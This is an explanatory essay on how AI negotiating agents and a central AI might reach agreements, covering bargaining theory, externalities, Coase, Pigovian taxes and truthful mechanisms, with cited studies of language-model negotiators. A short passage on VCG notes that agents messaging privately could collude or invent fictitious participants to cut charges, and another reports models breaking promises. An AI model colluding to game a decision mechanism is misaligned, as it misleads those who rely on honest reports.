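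With three parties, the prediction no longer holds. Binmore and colleagues describe an example by the economist Avner Shaked in which three players take turns making proposals, and each proposal needs the other two players' agreement. If waiting a round reduces the value by no more than half, every possible division can be a stable outcome, even one that gives a single player everything. If a player asks for more than the expected share, the players then expect everything to go to one of the other two, who was offered less than half and so does better by refusing.

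*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) says that no model of bargaining among many people has become standard, and suggests one in which each player chooses how tough to be. Being tougher brings a larger share but makes the talks more likely to collapse. The player with the largest share has the most to lose from a collapse and is therefore less tough, so the shares end up equal. This supports 16.67 euros each for the house, but it is one model among several, and three agents who bargain freely might agree on different shares.

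### Trading across several issues

When Ana and Chloe divide 40 euros, whatever one gains the other loses. When they negotiate several issues at once, both can do better if each gives way on the issues she cares about least.

Suppose that Ana also has the only garage, which is worth 15 euros a month to her and would be worth 35 to Chloe. Without payments, Ana won't give up the garage for nothing, and Chloe won't accept X by itself. But if the agents combine X with giving Chloe the garage, Ana gains 45 euros, Ben 10 and Chloe 15, still without payments. The Nash product is 6,750, almost three times that of Y alone.

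Nash gave a similar example with nine objects. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The pen is worth 10 to Bill but 1 to Jack, while the book is worth 4 to Jack and 2 to Bill. In the Nash solution, Bill trades everything he owns except the box for everything Jack owns except the hat. Bill gives up objects worth 8 to him for objects worth 20 to him, and Jack gives up objects worth 4 to him for objects worth 9 to him.

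To find such trades, agents have to learn one another's priorities, but an agent that reveals too much encourages the others to demand more in return. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) summarises earlier research on how language models handle this problem. The models could follow a negotiation over many rounds and infer priorities that the other side had not stated, but they were weaker at working out deals that create value for both sides. Opponents could also exploit them just by persisting.

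*From Chats to Markets* (2026) similarly found that buyer and seller agents usually reached a deal easily, but often not a good one. Across 160 tasks, a Claude model came close to the largest possible joint gain in 21.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. Only about 8% of each model's results also divided the gain fairly evenly, as measured by the Nash product.

### Humans, language models and a purpose-built trader

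*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI bargainers with people in the same game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players take turns proposing swaps, such as four red chips for three green ones, until each has made three proposals. If both other players accept a proposal, the software picks one of them at random to make the trade.

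The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games in groups of three and kept their gains as real money. Groups of GPT-4o agents and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents then played from the same starting positions. So did groups of *Bayesian agents*, programs the researchers wrote for this game. A Bayesian agent tracks which values the other players might have, rules some out after each response, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

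Qian and colleagues scored the groups against the largest surplus that a planner who knew everybody's values could create without making anyone worse off. Such a planner amounts to an ideal central AI. The averages below cover games with two, three and four colours.

| Players | Share of the largest possible surplus |
|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% |
| Humans and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

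Humans and GPT-4o did about equally well but traded differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and many said afterwards they had tried to be fair. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one. The other models readily accepted, but early trades used up chips that a player needed for better trades later. Groups of Bayesian agents created the largest surplus, even though the agents asked for more than they offered and often had their proposals turned down. Prompting the language models to compare several proposals before choosing one hardly helped.

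This generosity is a worry for users because a tougher opponent could exploit an agent that gives too much away, though such an agent does little harm among equally generous ones. The experiment didn't test this, because each group contained only one type of player. Both language models date from 2024, and the players couldn't talk to one another. The game also suited the Bayesian agents because their designers knew exactly how the software would draw the values, whereas nobody in a real house knows that much about Chloe's dislike of noise.

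### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

In the chip game, trades happen at once, so nobody has to trust a promise. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where one side has to help first and wait for its reward, as Chloe would. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two copies of the same model cross a board of coloured squares. A player has to give up a red chip to enter a red square and a blue chip to enter a blue one, but one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Players who reach the goal score 20 points plus 5 for each chip they have left, and those who don't reach it score nothing.

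The players can promise to pay for each other's moves. Without a contract, they broke 32% of these promises on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises, and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%. In other games, the players first spent up to eight turns negotiating a contract about who would pay for which squares. An AI judge turned the agreement into a machine-readable list, both players approved it, and the software enforced it.

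Across six models and 80 boards, these contracts raised the average joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the half of the boards where one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help, contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The contracts therefore increased the total on these boards without producing a joint gain, and a stronger player that expected this would have little reason to sign.

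Better deals were possible. For example, the weaker player could have covered two of the stronger player's moves in return for having one of its own covered. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models missed such deals because finding them meant working out a new route and a contract at the same time. Without contracts, no model got both players above their baselines on any of these boards.

Wyse and colleagues also tested contracts written in ordinary language, with the judge rereading the conversation before each move to decide what the contract covered. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 46% of games with these contracts, 61% with no contract and 79% with machine-readable contracts. Both kinds covered too few squares, so the players still needed further trades. With a contract in ordinary language, they proposed fewer trades and often refused them on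 the grounds that the contract was enough.

The tests used fairly small or older models, mostly with one game per board, so the exact figures may not carry over to current agents. But the results suggest that Chloe's agent should ask for a precise payment schedule instead of a friendly assurance that Ana will make it up to her.

### Cheaper deals and their limits

Even a mediocre bargainer may be useful if it can make deals that people would never have bothered to negotiate. *The Coasean Singularity?* argues that AI agents could potentially handle such deals, including the contracts, at very low cost. They could also start negotiating earlier and continue for longer. In one example from the paper, an agent begins negotiating a rental for summer 2027 in January 2026.

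In Rubinstein's model, the less the bargainers lose by waiting, the closer the outcome is to the Nash solution. But they also have less reason to settle. If the agents lost nothing by waiting, they could exchange offers forever while Ana went through another winter without a heat pump, so their users may need to set a deadline.

*The Coasean Singularity?* also includes several reservations. People may be unable to say what they want, and better models won't necessarily fix that. Agents may also create new problems when everyone uses them. For example, applying for a job has become so easy that some employers receive several times as many applications as before and struggle to find the right person. Firms may also find ways to confuse agents. They found ways to make prices hard to compare online, which is partly why price differences between sellers persisted even though many economists expected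 the internet to eliminate them. If a few large companies control the best agents, they could keep much of the benefit.

In a published response, the economist David Rothschild adds that big platforms could keep transaction costs high by refusing to let their agents communicate with outside ones. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, he also argues that researchers should compare agents with the people who would otherwise do the job, but too often compare them with an all-knowing ideal. By that standard, GPT-4o looks respectable in the three-colour chip game, where it captured 62% of the possible surplus and humans captured 59%.

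Easier communication can help central procedures as well as bargaining. *The Coasean Singularity?* gives the example of *deferred acceptance*, which matches people with jobs or schools. Applicants approach their first choice, each employer or school provisionally keeps the best applicants so far, and those it rejects try their next choice until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. The procedure works well but needs long rankings that few people have the patience to write. In an experiment the paper cites, a language model read workers' short descriptions of the tasks they liked and ranked a large set of tasks more accurately than the workers ranked a smaller one. If an agent can easily explain Chloe's wishes to other agents, it could explain them just as easily to a central AI.

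## Protecting people outside the agreement

The agents of Ana, Ben and Chloe settle on option Y, the pump against Dev's wall, if they can't pay one another. Y brings the three of them 44 euros a month and costs Dev 30, so the four people together gain 14, compared with 30 under Z. If the noise cost Dev 50 euros a month, Y would leave the four together 6 euros worse off than having no pump. The agents would still choose it, because their calculation doesn't include Dev's loss.

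Payments within the house would protect Dev only by luck, because they make X the best deal and X doesn't affect the neighbour. The examples below allow payments but rule out X, for instance because Chloe refuses to sleep next to a pump at any price. The three would then choose Y and share the 44 euros.

### Three rules for outsiders

An *externality constraint* is a rule about what an agreement may do to outsiders. It can take at least three forms.

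The simplest protection is to ban any deal that leaves an outsider worse off than the baseline. This rules out Y and leaves Z. It is enough to show that Dev loses something, without measuring how much. But the ban would also rule out Y if Y cost Dev a single euro, even though Y would then be much better overall. Krier has a similar complaint about a part of London where he used to live. It closed its roads to most cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers. He would let taxis pay a fee to cut through and let emergency traffic through for free.

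Another rule is full compensation. The household may choose Y if it pays Dev the 30 euros a month that Y costs Dev, which leaves 14 euros to share, less than 5 each. Z gives them 10 each, so they choose Z. If Y cost Dev only one euro, they would pay it and choose Y. Dev never loses under this rule, but someone has to find out how much Y would cost Dev, who has a reason to exaggerate.

Under the last rule, the household pays for the harm, for example to the local council. A charge of 30 euros leaves the same 14 to share. Any charge above 14 makes Z the better choice, so the council could be quite wrong about Dev's loss and still get the right result. With a charge of 10, the household would have 34 euros left under Y and would choose it.

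| Rule | Left for the household under Y | Dev's result under Y |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 44 | -30 |
| Ban on harm | Y not allowed | – |
| Full compensation | 14 | 0 |
| Charge of 30, paid to the council | 14 | -30 |

The council should not necessarily pass the money on to Dev. According to *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021), the economist William Baumol argued in 1972 that payments to victims should not rise with the harm they suffer, although he accepted lump sums. The usual reason is that someone who is fully compensated has no incentive to avoid the harm, for instance by moving the bed to a quieter room.

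A central AI could follow any of these rules. If it adds Dev's figures to everyone else's, it is in effect pricing the harm. Y then scores 14 and Z scores 30. But this does not guarantee that Dev is protected. If Ana's gain from Y rose by 20 euros, Y would have the higher total, and Dev would lose 30 euros a month with nothing in return.

### Who counts, and who speaks for them

Each rule needs a list of outsiders, and it isn't obvious who belongs on it. The house's gas supplier will lose business under every option. If that counted as harm, a ban on harming outsiders would block every heat pump purchase. Economists usually leave such losses out, because the money the supplier no longer receives stays with its customers. But a 1986 paper by Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz, which Krier cites, showed that externalities are the norm when information is imperfect and some markets are missing.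 Someone therefore has to decide which effects are large or direct enough to matter.

It seems more sensible to let outsiders object only to the harm a deal does them than to make them parties with a full veto. Making Dev a party would avoid the need to draw up rules, but Dev could then also veto Z, a roof pump that makes no difference to Dev. Under the Nash solution, the four would share Z's 30 euros a month equally, so Dev would collect 7.50 a month just for agreeing to it.

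People outside an agreement also need to hear about it and have someone to argue for them. Krier suggests that a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party should have to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access. For people who can't afford an agent, he proposes that governments or charities provide one, much as courts provide public defenders. He would fund this generously for matters such as health care and democratic decisions, but not for disputes over garage parking or lawn ornaments. A noisy heat pump is arguably closer to the second group, so Dev might have to pay for an agent.

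The hardest people to represent are those who don't know they are losing anything. When homeowners block a new building, the people who would have lived there pay higher rents or travel further to work, but few of them could name the building. Krier wants agents to represent these people and to make any coalition that blocks a project compensate them for their losses. He doesn't explain how to calculate those losses. The agents can't simply ask their users, who may not know the project would have helped them. Some of the people who lose out may not have an agent yet, such as whoever rents Dev's house in ten years.

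### Bargaining with the neighbour

If Dev does have an agent, the household can negotiate with it. The *Coase theorem*, named for a 1960 article by Ronald Coase, suggests that this could be enough. In the version that Deryugina and colleagues give, if property rights are clear and transactions cost nothing, people can bargain their way to an outcome that can't be improved for one of them without making another worse off. Under the same conditions, they reach the same outcome no matter who holds the rights.

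If Dev has a right to a quiet wall, the household can only choose Z without Dev's consent. Y would bring the household 14 euros more, but Dev would want at least 30 euros to agree, so the pump goes on the roof. If the household instead has a right to use the wall, switching from Y to Z costs it 14 euros and saves Dev 30. Dev will therefore pay the household between 14 and 30 euros to switch, and the pump again goes on the roof.

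The general proof is short. Let H(a) be what the household gains from option *a*, and let D(a) be what Dev gains, which may be negative. Let F be what the household gets if it makes no deal with Dev. Suppose Dev makes the offer. The household will accept anything that leaves it with F, so Dev can end up with

D(a) + H(a) − F.

F is 30 if Dev holds the right and 44 if the household does, but it doesn't depend on which option Dev proposes. Dev therefore does best by proposing Z, the option with the largest total for everybody, D(a) + H(a).

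Deryugina and colleagues and Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, list the conditions that the theorem needs. Together they come to this:

- Everyone knows who has which rights, and courts enforce contracts.
- Negotiating costs nothing.
- The parties know one another's preferences.
- They act rationally.
- Money that changes hands doesn't alter what people want. If 14 euros a month would leave Dev short of food, Dev may have to put up with the noise.
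- People put the same value on a right whether they are buying it or selling it.

Coase did not seem to think that most real situations met such conditions. AI agents could help with the cost of negotiating, and perhaps with the lack of information. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model in which one player's choices harm another and both have to learn from experience what each choice is worth. When the harmed player can't pay the other to change course, their combined benefit stays below its maximum however long they play. When payments are possible, the harmed player can learn which offers work, and over time the pair make the best joint choice in nearly every round. This suits repeated decisions, such as a delivery truck's daily route, better than one-time decisions, such as a household's purchase of a heat pump.

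Evidence is mixed on how much property rights affect bargaining. In a laboratory experiment, Bar-Gill and Engel found that property rights had only a limited effect on whether people bargained efficiently. But Deryugina and colleagues concluded from prominent court cases that disagreement over whether the polluter had a right to pollute was a major reason people went to court instead of making a deal. They could report only a few private deals, including one that a co-author made by offering neighbours pears to stop calling the police about a college band's practice sessions. Nobody systematically records such deals, so it is hard to say how often bargaining succeeds outside the laboratory.

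### Why people may stay out of the talks

Strictly speaking, the Coase theorem is about two parties. If the noise reaches ten neighbours, bargaining may fail even though it costs nothing. *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 1997) argues that voluntary bargaining has two stages, in which people first decide whether to take part and then only the participants bargain.

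Suppose a supermarket has the right to run a loud fan and would replace it for 65 euros a month. Each of ten neighbours would gain 10 euros a month from the quiet, or 100 in all, so a deal is possible. If all ten share the cost equally, each pays 6.50 and comes out 3.50 ahead. But if one stays out, the other nine still gain 90 euros by paying 65, so they go ahead, and the tenth gets the quiet for free.

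The others can reason in the same way. Each person gains by leaving until only seven remain, since six would not spend 65 euros on a benefit of 60. Each of the seven pays 9.29 euros and gains 71 cents, while the three who stayed out gain 10 euros each, so everyone wants to be one of the three. It is also possible that nobody joins, since no one would pay 65 euros alone.

If joining the talks takes a euro's worth of each person's time, the seven would gain less than that by joining, so they wouldn't join either, and the fan would stay. Dixit and Olson found the same pattern in their model. The results ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even a very small transaction cost was enough to disrupt the efficient one.

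AI agents could reduce that euro to a fraction of a cent, which would make the deal among seven possible again. But they would not settle who must join, and an agent that served its user well would try to keep that user out. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition in a nanosecond and naming the price at which they would accept a factory's pollution. His example works because the factory has to buy the residents' consent, so they receive money. If the factory already had the right to pollute, the residents would have to raise money to stop it, and each agent would have a reason to leave the paying to the other 9,999.

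Perhaps the neighbours could agree that each will pay 6.50 euros only if all ten do, so that nobody could get the quiet for free. But if one person refused, the other nine could still gain 25 euros by going ahead, so the threat to cancel is hard to believe.

*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) answers two other objections with an example in which the buyer can exclude others. The first objection is that property rights were never well defined, because nobody can shut a neighbour out of a quiet street. The second is that people should simply coordinate on an efficient result, since one is possible. In the example, two families share an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and share the gain equally, each comes out 8 ahead.

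But suppose the first family refuses to discuss it until a cable is in place. The second family then does best to buy the poor cable and sell access to it for 10, half of what access is worth to the first family. The second family gains 5 and the first gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by cooperating. The total gain falls only from 16 to 15, but the families have no stable way to end up with the good cable, except by luck if each decides at random. The argument assumes that the first family can ignore all offers until the cable is in place, and that it can't make an offer of its own before then. Ellingsen and Paltseva accept that the second assumption is debatable.

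People seem to do better than the theory predicts. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game in the laboratory and found that groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than expected, especially when they were large. AI agents might not do as well, because some people may join out of a sense of fairness that their agents don't share.

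Dixit and Olson's remedy is a form of coercion. In the street example, the council could make all ten neighbours pay 6.50 each, which would leave them all better off. A central AI with authority over the street could do the same if it knew that all ten really wanted the quiet.

### Firms that cannot hold one another to a deal

In Dixit and Olson's model, those who join an agreement can rely on one another's promises, but *The AI Layoff Trap* looks at a case where they can't. When a firm replaces a worker with AI, it saves on wages, but the worker has less to spend, which also reduces sales at the firm's competitors.

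In a simple example, ten firms can each save 6 euros by automating a task. Each time a firm does so, the worker who loses the job spends 10 euros less on the ten firms' products, so every firm loses 1 euro. The firm that automates gains 5 euros overall, while the other nine lose 9 euros in total. If all ten automate, each saves 6 euros but loses 10, which leaves it 4 euros worse off. The workers are worse off too, because they have lost their income. Still, each firm does better by automating whatever the others do. It gains 5 euros instead of 0 if none of the others automate, and loses 4 instead of 9 if they all do.

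If the workers' agents bargained for severance pay, firms would save less by automating and laid-off workers would have more to spend. This would reduce the harm to competing firms but rarely eliminate it.

The ten firms could instead agree to limit automation, but each would gain by breaking the pact, and the others would struggle to prevent this. Competitors can't see how much a firm has automated, so they can't write an enforceable contract. By the time they found out, the change would be hard to reverse. Each firm's effect on any other is also too small to be worth a separate negotiation.

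A firm would also rather not join. If nine firms formed a pact and kept to it, the tenth would gain 5 euros by staying out, and each of the nine would lose 1 euro because of the tenth.

The paper concludes that the obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs, but this depends on what counts as a transaction cost. Krier includes the cost of enforcing promises. If agents could reliably check how much each firm had automated, a binding pact might become possible, though the firms would still have to be persuaded to join. The paper's result also comes from a mathematical model and depends on laid-off workers not recovering their income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, they would spend more, and firms would automate too little.

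The paper's remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating the task causes other firms. In the example, the tax is 9 euros, so automating a task to save 6 euros is no longer worthwhile. Unlike a competitor, a tax authority can demand to see payrolls and purchasing records.

### Correcting prices from the centre

Economists call this a *Pigovian tax*, after Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 recommended taxing harmful externalities and subsidizing beneficial ones. Parson proposes applying the idea to the whole economy. In the version of his thought experiment that he calls "Pigovian Max", buyers and sellers agree on prices as they do now, and the AI adds a tax or subsidy before they commit. It works like a sales tax, except that the amount varies by transaction. Parson suggests that a fairly small number of goods, including fossil fuels, water and toxic chemicals, might account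 for most of the harm. If so, people would hardly notice the system when buying other goods. Where a tax would have to be very high, as it might for fossil fuels, the AI might phase it in slowly to limit disruption.

To set the tax, the AI has to estimate a product's effects on the world and how much people mind them. It would probably be better at estimating the effects, since it could combine expert knowledge about production, pollution and the environment. To estimate how much people mind, governments now rely on surveys and on clues from people's behaviour. Parson calls these methods quite crude, and critics doubt that such estimates mean much when no one is buying or selling anything. Improving on these methods is a low standard, but Parson is confident that Max could meet it, because at worst it could copy them, and it could probably design better surveys and checks.

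For the heat pump, the AI could calculate the noise at Dev's wall from the pump's specifications and estimate the cost of that noise, perhaps by comparing house prices on loud and quiet streets. That estimate describes an average person, but Dev may work nights and sleep during the day. The household still chooses Z if the estimate is 20 euros, but chooses Y if it is 10. Bargaining would at least begin with Dev's own figure, though Dev might inflate it.

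Coase had a different objection to Pigou. He thought it was wrong to ask only how to restrain the person who causes the harm, since restraint harms that person too. If Dev could block out the noise with better windows for 5 euros a month, Y plus the windows would bring the four people 39 euros, against 30 for Z. In a negotiation, the household could offer Dev 10 euros a month to fit the windows, and everyone would be better off than under Z. A charge of 30 euros, based on the noise alone, would lead the household to put the pump on the roof instead. A central AI could also find the better solution, but only if it asked about Dev's windows as well as the pump.

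Parson suggests that when the science is too uncertain to price a harm, the AI could start from a limit, such as a cap on the total amount of some pollutant. A political process might set the cap, or the AI might propose one based on how cautious it has been told to be. The AI would then set the taxes that would keep the economy under the cap at the lowest cost. This avoids putting a value on every unit of harm, though whoever chooses the cap is still weighing harm against cost.

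### Harms without a price

Some harms are so large that charging for them makes no sense, because nobody could pay for the damage and the victims might not be alive to receive compensation. Krier gives the example of a "recipe for ruin", a discovery that would let one person threaten civilisation, such as an easy way to make a nuclear weapon or a devastating pathogen.

Krier therefore wants the state to decide what agents may never do. An agent would have to put the law before its user's wishes, so it could not help anyone obtain materials for a bioweapon, however much that person offered to pay. Companies could add their own restrictions within those limits, and the user would decide the rest.

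This is a ban on harming outsiders, and it makes sense here. A ban ignores how much the parties would gain. That made it seem too strict for a slightly noisy pump, where the harm was small, but it hardly matters when the harm could be unlimited. The difficult cases are in between, where the parties intend no harm and a disaster is possible but unlikely. If the household's pump might leak a flammable gas under Dev's window, an expected loss of a few cents a month would be a poor guide to whether Dev should have to accept the risk. Building codes deal with such risks by requiring a safe distance, and neither the household's agents nor a central AI should be free to trade that distance away.

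## Incentives to tell the truth

In the examples so far, Ana, Ben and Chloe reported their gains and losses honestly. But people can often do better by lying, whether a central AI makes the decision or their agents bargain over it.

Suppose a central AI adds up the three users' figures and ignores Dev's. If everyone is honest, it chooses X by 50 to 44, and Chloe loses 20 euros a month. If she claims that X would cost her 40, X's total drops to 30 and the AI chooses Y, which brings her 8 euros. Her lie costs Ana 36 euros a month and Dev 30. Ana could respond by claiming that X is worth 80 to her, which would put X ahead again, 50 to 44. Nobody can measure how much Chloe minds noise, so the claims could keep rising.

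Lying can also benefit the liar when agents bargain. Suppose the agents can arrange payments, a rule protects Dev by excluding Y, and everyone shares the reported surplus equally, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

| Loss from X that Chloe claims | Agreement | True gain for Ana and for Ben | True gain for Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the truth) | X | 16.67 | 16.67 |
| 35 | X | 11.67 | 26.67 |
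| 45 | Z | 10 | 10 |

If Chloe claims a loss of 35 euros, the agents calculate that X brings a surplus of only 35, or 11.67 each. They pay her 46.67 to cover the claimed loss and her share of the surplus. Her real loss is 20, so she gains 26.67. Each extra euro she claims earns her 67 cents, up to a claim of 40. Above 40, X appears to be worth less than Z, and the agents put the pump on the roof.

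Chloe doesn't know where this limit is, because she doesn't know what X is worth to Ana. Ana also has a reason to lie. If she alone lied and said X was worth 50 euros to her instead of 60, her gain would rise from 16.67 to 23.33 euros. But if Ana claims 50 and Chloe claims a loss of 35, X seems to bring only 25 euros in total, and each person ends up with 10.

A *truthful mechanism* is one in which no one gains by misreporting their preferences. Economists have worked out in some detail when such mechanisms exist and what designers must give up to use them.

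### Voting rules

Truthful mechanisms are rare without payments. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick one option from people's rankings. If at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, every rule sometimes rewards misreporting unless it has a dictator, a person whose favourite among those options always wins. Allan Gibbard later showed that leaving part of the decision to chance hardly helps. For example, drawing one housemate's name from a hat and choosing that person's favourite is truthful, but it ignores what the others want.

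The problem arises in the house if each person votes for one option and a random draw settles ties. Honest votes produce a three-way tie, which on average costs Chloe 67 cents a month because X might win. If she votes for Y instead of Z, her favourite, Y wins with two votes and she gains 8 euros.

Some kinds of decision have better rules. Suppose the housemates are choosing a temperature, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal. Chloe's ideal is 19 degrees, Ben's is 21 and Ana's is 23. If the AI chooses the middle of the three, it picks 21, and Chloe can't lower that by asking for 13. If it took the average, asking for 13 would get her exactly 19. Choosing the middle value is a truthful rule here because everyone's preferences fit the same scale. The rule would not be truthful for the heat pump if somebody might prefer both X and Z to Y.

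### Charging people for their influence

With payments, there is a truthful mechanism that always chooses the option with the highest total. Economists call it the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, or VCG. The AI asks everyone what each option is worth to them and chooses the option with the highest total. It then charges each person for the loss that their presence causes the others:

charge = (the others' highest possible total) − (the others' total under the chosen option)

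In the house, the AI chooses X, with these charges:

| | Others' highest possible total | Others' total under X | Charge | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | -10 | 30 | 30 |
| Ben | 40 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Chloe | 70 | 70 | 0 | -20 |

Without Ana, the AI would choose Y or Z, and Ben and Chloe would gain 20 euros between them. Under X they lose 10 euros, so Ana pays the difference of 30 euros. Ben and Chloe pay nothing because the AI would still choose X if either of them were absent.

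Ana has no reason to lie, because her final result equals everyone's total under the chosen option, minus 20. She can't change the 20, which depends only on what Ben and Chloe report. So she wants the AI to choose the option with the highest total, which it does if she is honest. If Chloe claims a loss of 40 to get Y, she reduces Ana and Ben's combined gain from 70 to 36. The AI charges her 34 euros, and she ends up 26 euros worse off instead of the 20 she would lose by being honest.

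The 30 euros that Ana pays must go outside the house, to a charity or anyone else whose report doesn't affect the decision. If the AI shared the money among the three, Chloe could increase her share by claiming a loss of 25 euros, because the AI would still choose X but would charge Ana 35. When the money goes outside the house, the three keep only 20 of the 50 euros that X brings, less than they would get from Z. *VCG* also leaves Chloe 20 euros worse off than with no pump.

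*Aggregation* adds that groups can manipulate VCG by colluding or inventing people. In the house, Ana could secretly pay Ben to claim that X is worth 40 euros to him instead of 10. Ana's charge would then drop from 30 euros to zero, and Ben's would stay at zero. A fictitious fourth housemate who claimed 30 euros for X would have the same effect. Agents that can message each other privately might find such arrangements easily.

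The AI could instead try to make sure that everyone gains. One way is to pay each person the sum of what the others gain and charge them the sum of what the others lose. Each of the three would then end up with the full 50 euros, and nobody would have a reason to lie. But an outsider would have to contribute 100 euros a month. According to *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (2026), a shared project with *n* people needs an outside contribution of *n* − 1 times the surplus. The AI could recover the money by charging people to take part, but each person's charge can't depend on their own report, so it has to be low enough that they would still join if they gained much less.

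### What it costs to let people refuse

*Voluntary participation* means no one ends up worse off than if they had stayed out. It is the main attraction of bargaining between agents, but it makes truthfulness much harder to achieve.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) examines the simplest case, with one buyer and one seller. Suppose Ana wants to rent Chloe's parking space. The space is worth between 0 and 60 euros a month to each of them, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only her own figure. Ideally, Ana would get the space whenever it is worth more to her than to Chloe.

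A truthful mechanism could achieve this by having Ana pay Chloe's figure and Chloe receive Ana's. If the space is worth 39 euros to Ana and 21 to Chloe, Ana pays 21 and Chloe receives 39. Neither can improve her price by lying, but someone else has to provide the 18-euro difference. This subsidy averages 10 euros, which is also the average value of the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy is enough, so without a subsidy, no form of bargaining that lets both sides refuse can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens.

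They also worked out the best possible result without a subsidy. Ana and Chloe trade only if the space is worth at least 15 euros more to Ana, which is a quarter of the range. A simple procedure achieves this. Both name a price at the same time, and if Ana's is at least as high as Chloe's, they trade at the average of the two. It isn't a truthful mechanism, since each does best by shading her price:

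- Ana offers two-thirds of her value plus 5 euros.
- Chloe asks for two-thirds of her value plus 15 euros.

If the space is worth 39 euros to Ana and 21 to Chloe, Ana offers 31, Chloe asks for 29, and they trade at 30. If it is worth only 33 to Ana, she offers 27 and there is no deal, although a trade would have gained them a total of 12 euros.

We can calculate the loss from these missed trades by measuring values as fractions of the 60 euros. A value difference of *d* in Ana's favour has probability density 1 − *d*, so the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) over the differences at which they trade. This is 1/6 if they make every worthwhile trade and 9/64 if they trade only when *d* is at least 1/4. The best possible bargaining therefore achieves 27/32, or about 84%, of the ideal gain.

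That loss is fairly modest. It would be larger if a company ran the trading platform and set its rules to maximize profit. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, such a company arranges a trade only when the values differ by at least 30 euros, which cuts the total gain to half the ideal. Some patterns of values need not cause any loss. If the space could only be worth 15 or 60 euros to Chloe and 0 or 45 to Ana, they could trade at 30 whenever both were willing, without missing any beneficial trade.

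Another solution is to require everyone to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite a mechanism by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet that always makes the best decision without a subsidy. Nobody gains by lying if they expect the others to be honest. Participation has to be mandatory because some people can expect to lose by taking part.

### Large groups

The loss is much worse when many people have to agree. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) considers a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. Each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them, and these values are independent. Under mild conditions, the probability that the group agrees to a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the group grows.

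Suppose the residents of a street want to build a noise barrier that benefits everybody, whether they pay or not. It is worth between €0 and €100 to each resident, with every amount equally likely, and costs €25 per resident. The average value is €50, so with many residents the barrier is almost certain to be worth about twice its cost.

But residents can pretend to value it less than they do. A truthful mechanism has to make this pointless by charging people with high values less than they would be willing to pay. Economists subtract this discount from a person's value *v* to get the *virtual value*. In this example the discount is 1 − *v*, so the virtual value is

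*v* − (1 − *v*) = 2*v* − 1.

When the barrier is built, the mechanism can on average collect no more than the residents' virtual values. A resident's virtual value, 2*v* − 1, averages zero, which is less than each resident's 0.25 share of the cost. The street can therefore afford the barrier only when its residents value it unusually highly. With ten residents, the best possible mechanism builds the barrier about one time in five, although it is worth building more than 99% of the time. With a hundred residents, it builds the barrier less than one time in 10,000.

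*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) explains why people have less reason to tell the truth in larger groups. People who would gain from a change have a reason to understate their gain, and people who would lose have a reason to exaggerate their loss. The risk of blocking a deal they want discourages them from lying. But in a large group one person's report hardly affects the decision, so they have little to lose by lying.

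Earlier research suggested that if people's values are even slightly correlated, a designer could in theory check Ana's report against her neighbours' reports, using bets that pay off only if she is honest. Lehrer and Neeman doubt that a designer could know enough about what people believe about one another to do this. They prove that bargaining still fails in large groups if people's values are correlated only with their neighbours' values and the rule treats everyone alike. An AI with detailed data on everybody might come closer to having the knowledge these bets require, but it would have to treat people differently depending on who they are.

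Lehrer and Neeman give the example of American oil fields, where several landowners often share one reservoir. Running such a field as a unit is generally agreed to be more efficient. But in 1975, more than a century after oil was discovered in the United States, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not completely unified. This fits the theory, but doesn't rule out other causes.

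Faster negotiation would not remove this obstacle, because each agent would still do best by understating what a shared benefit is worth to its user. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) finds a similarly stark failure when a profit-seeking firm supplies the shared benefit and the cost per person stays constant as the group grows. The problem is milder when people who don't pay can be kept out, as with a swimming pool behind a locked gate.

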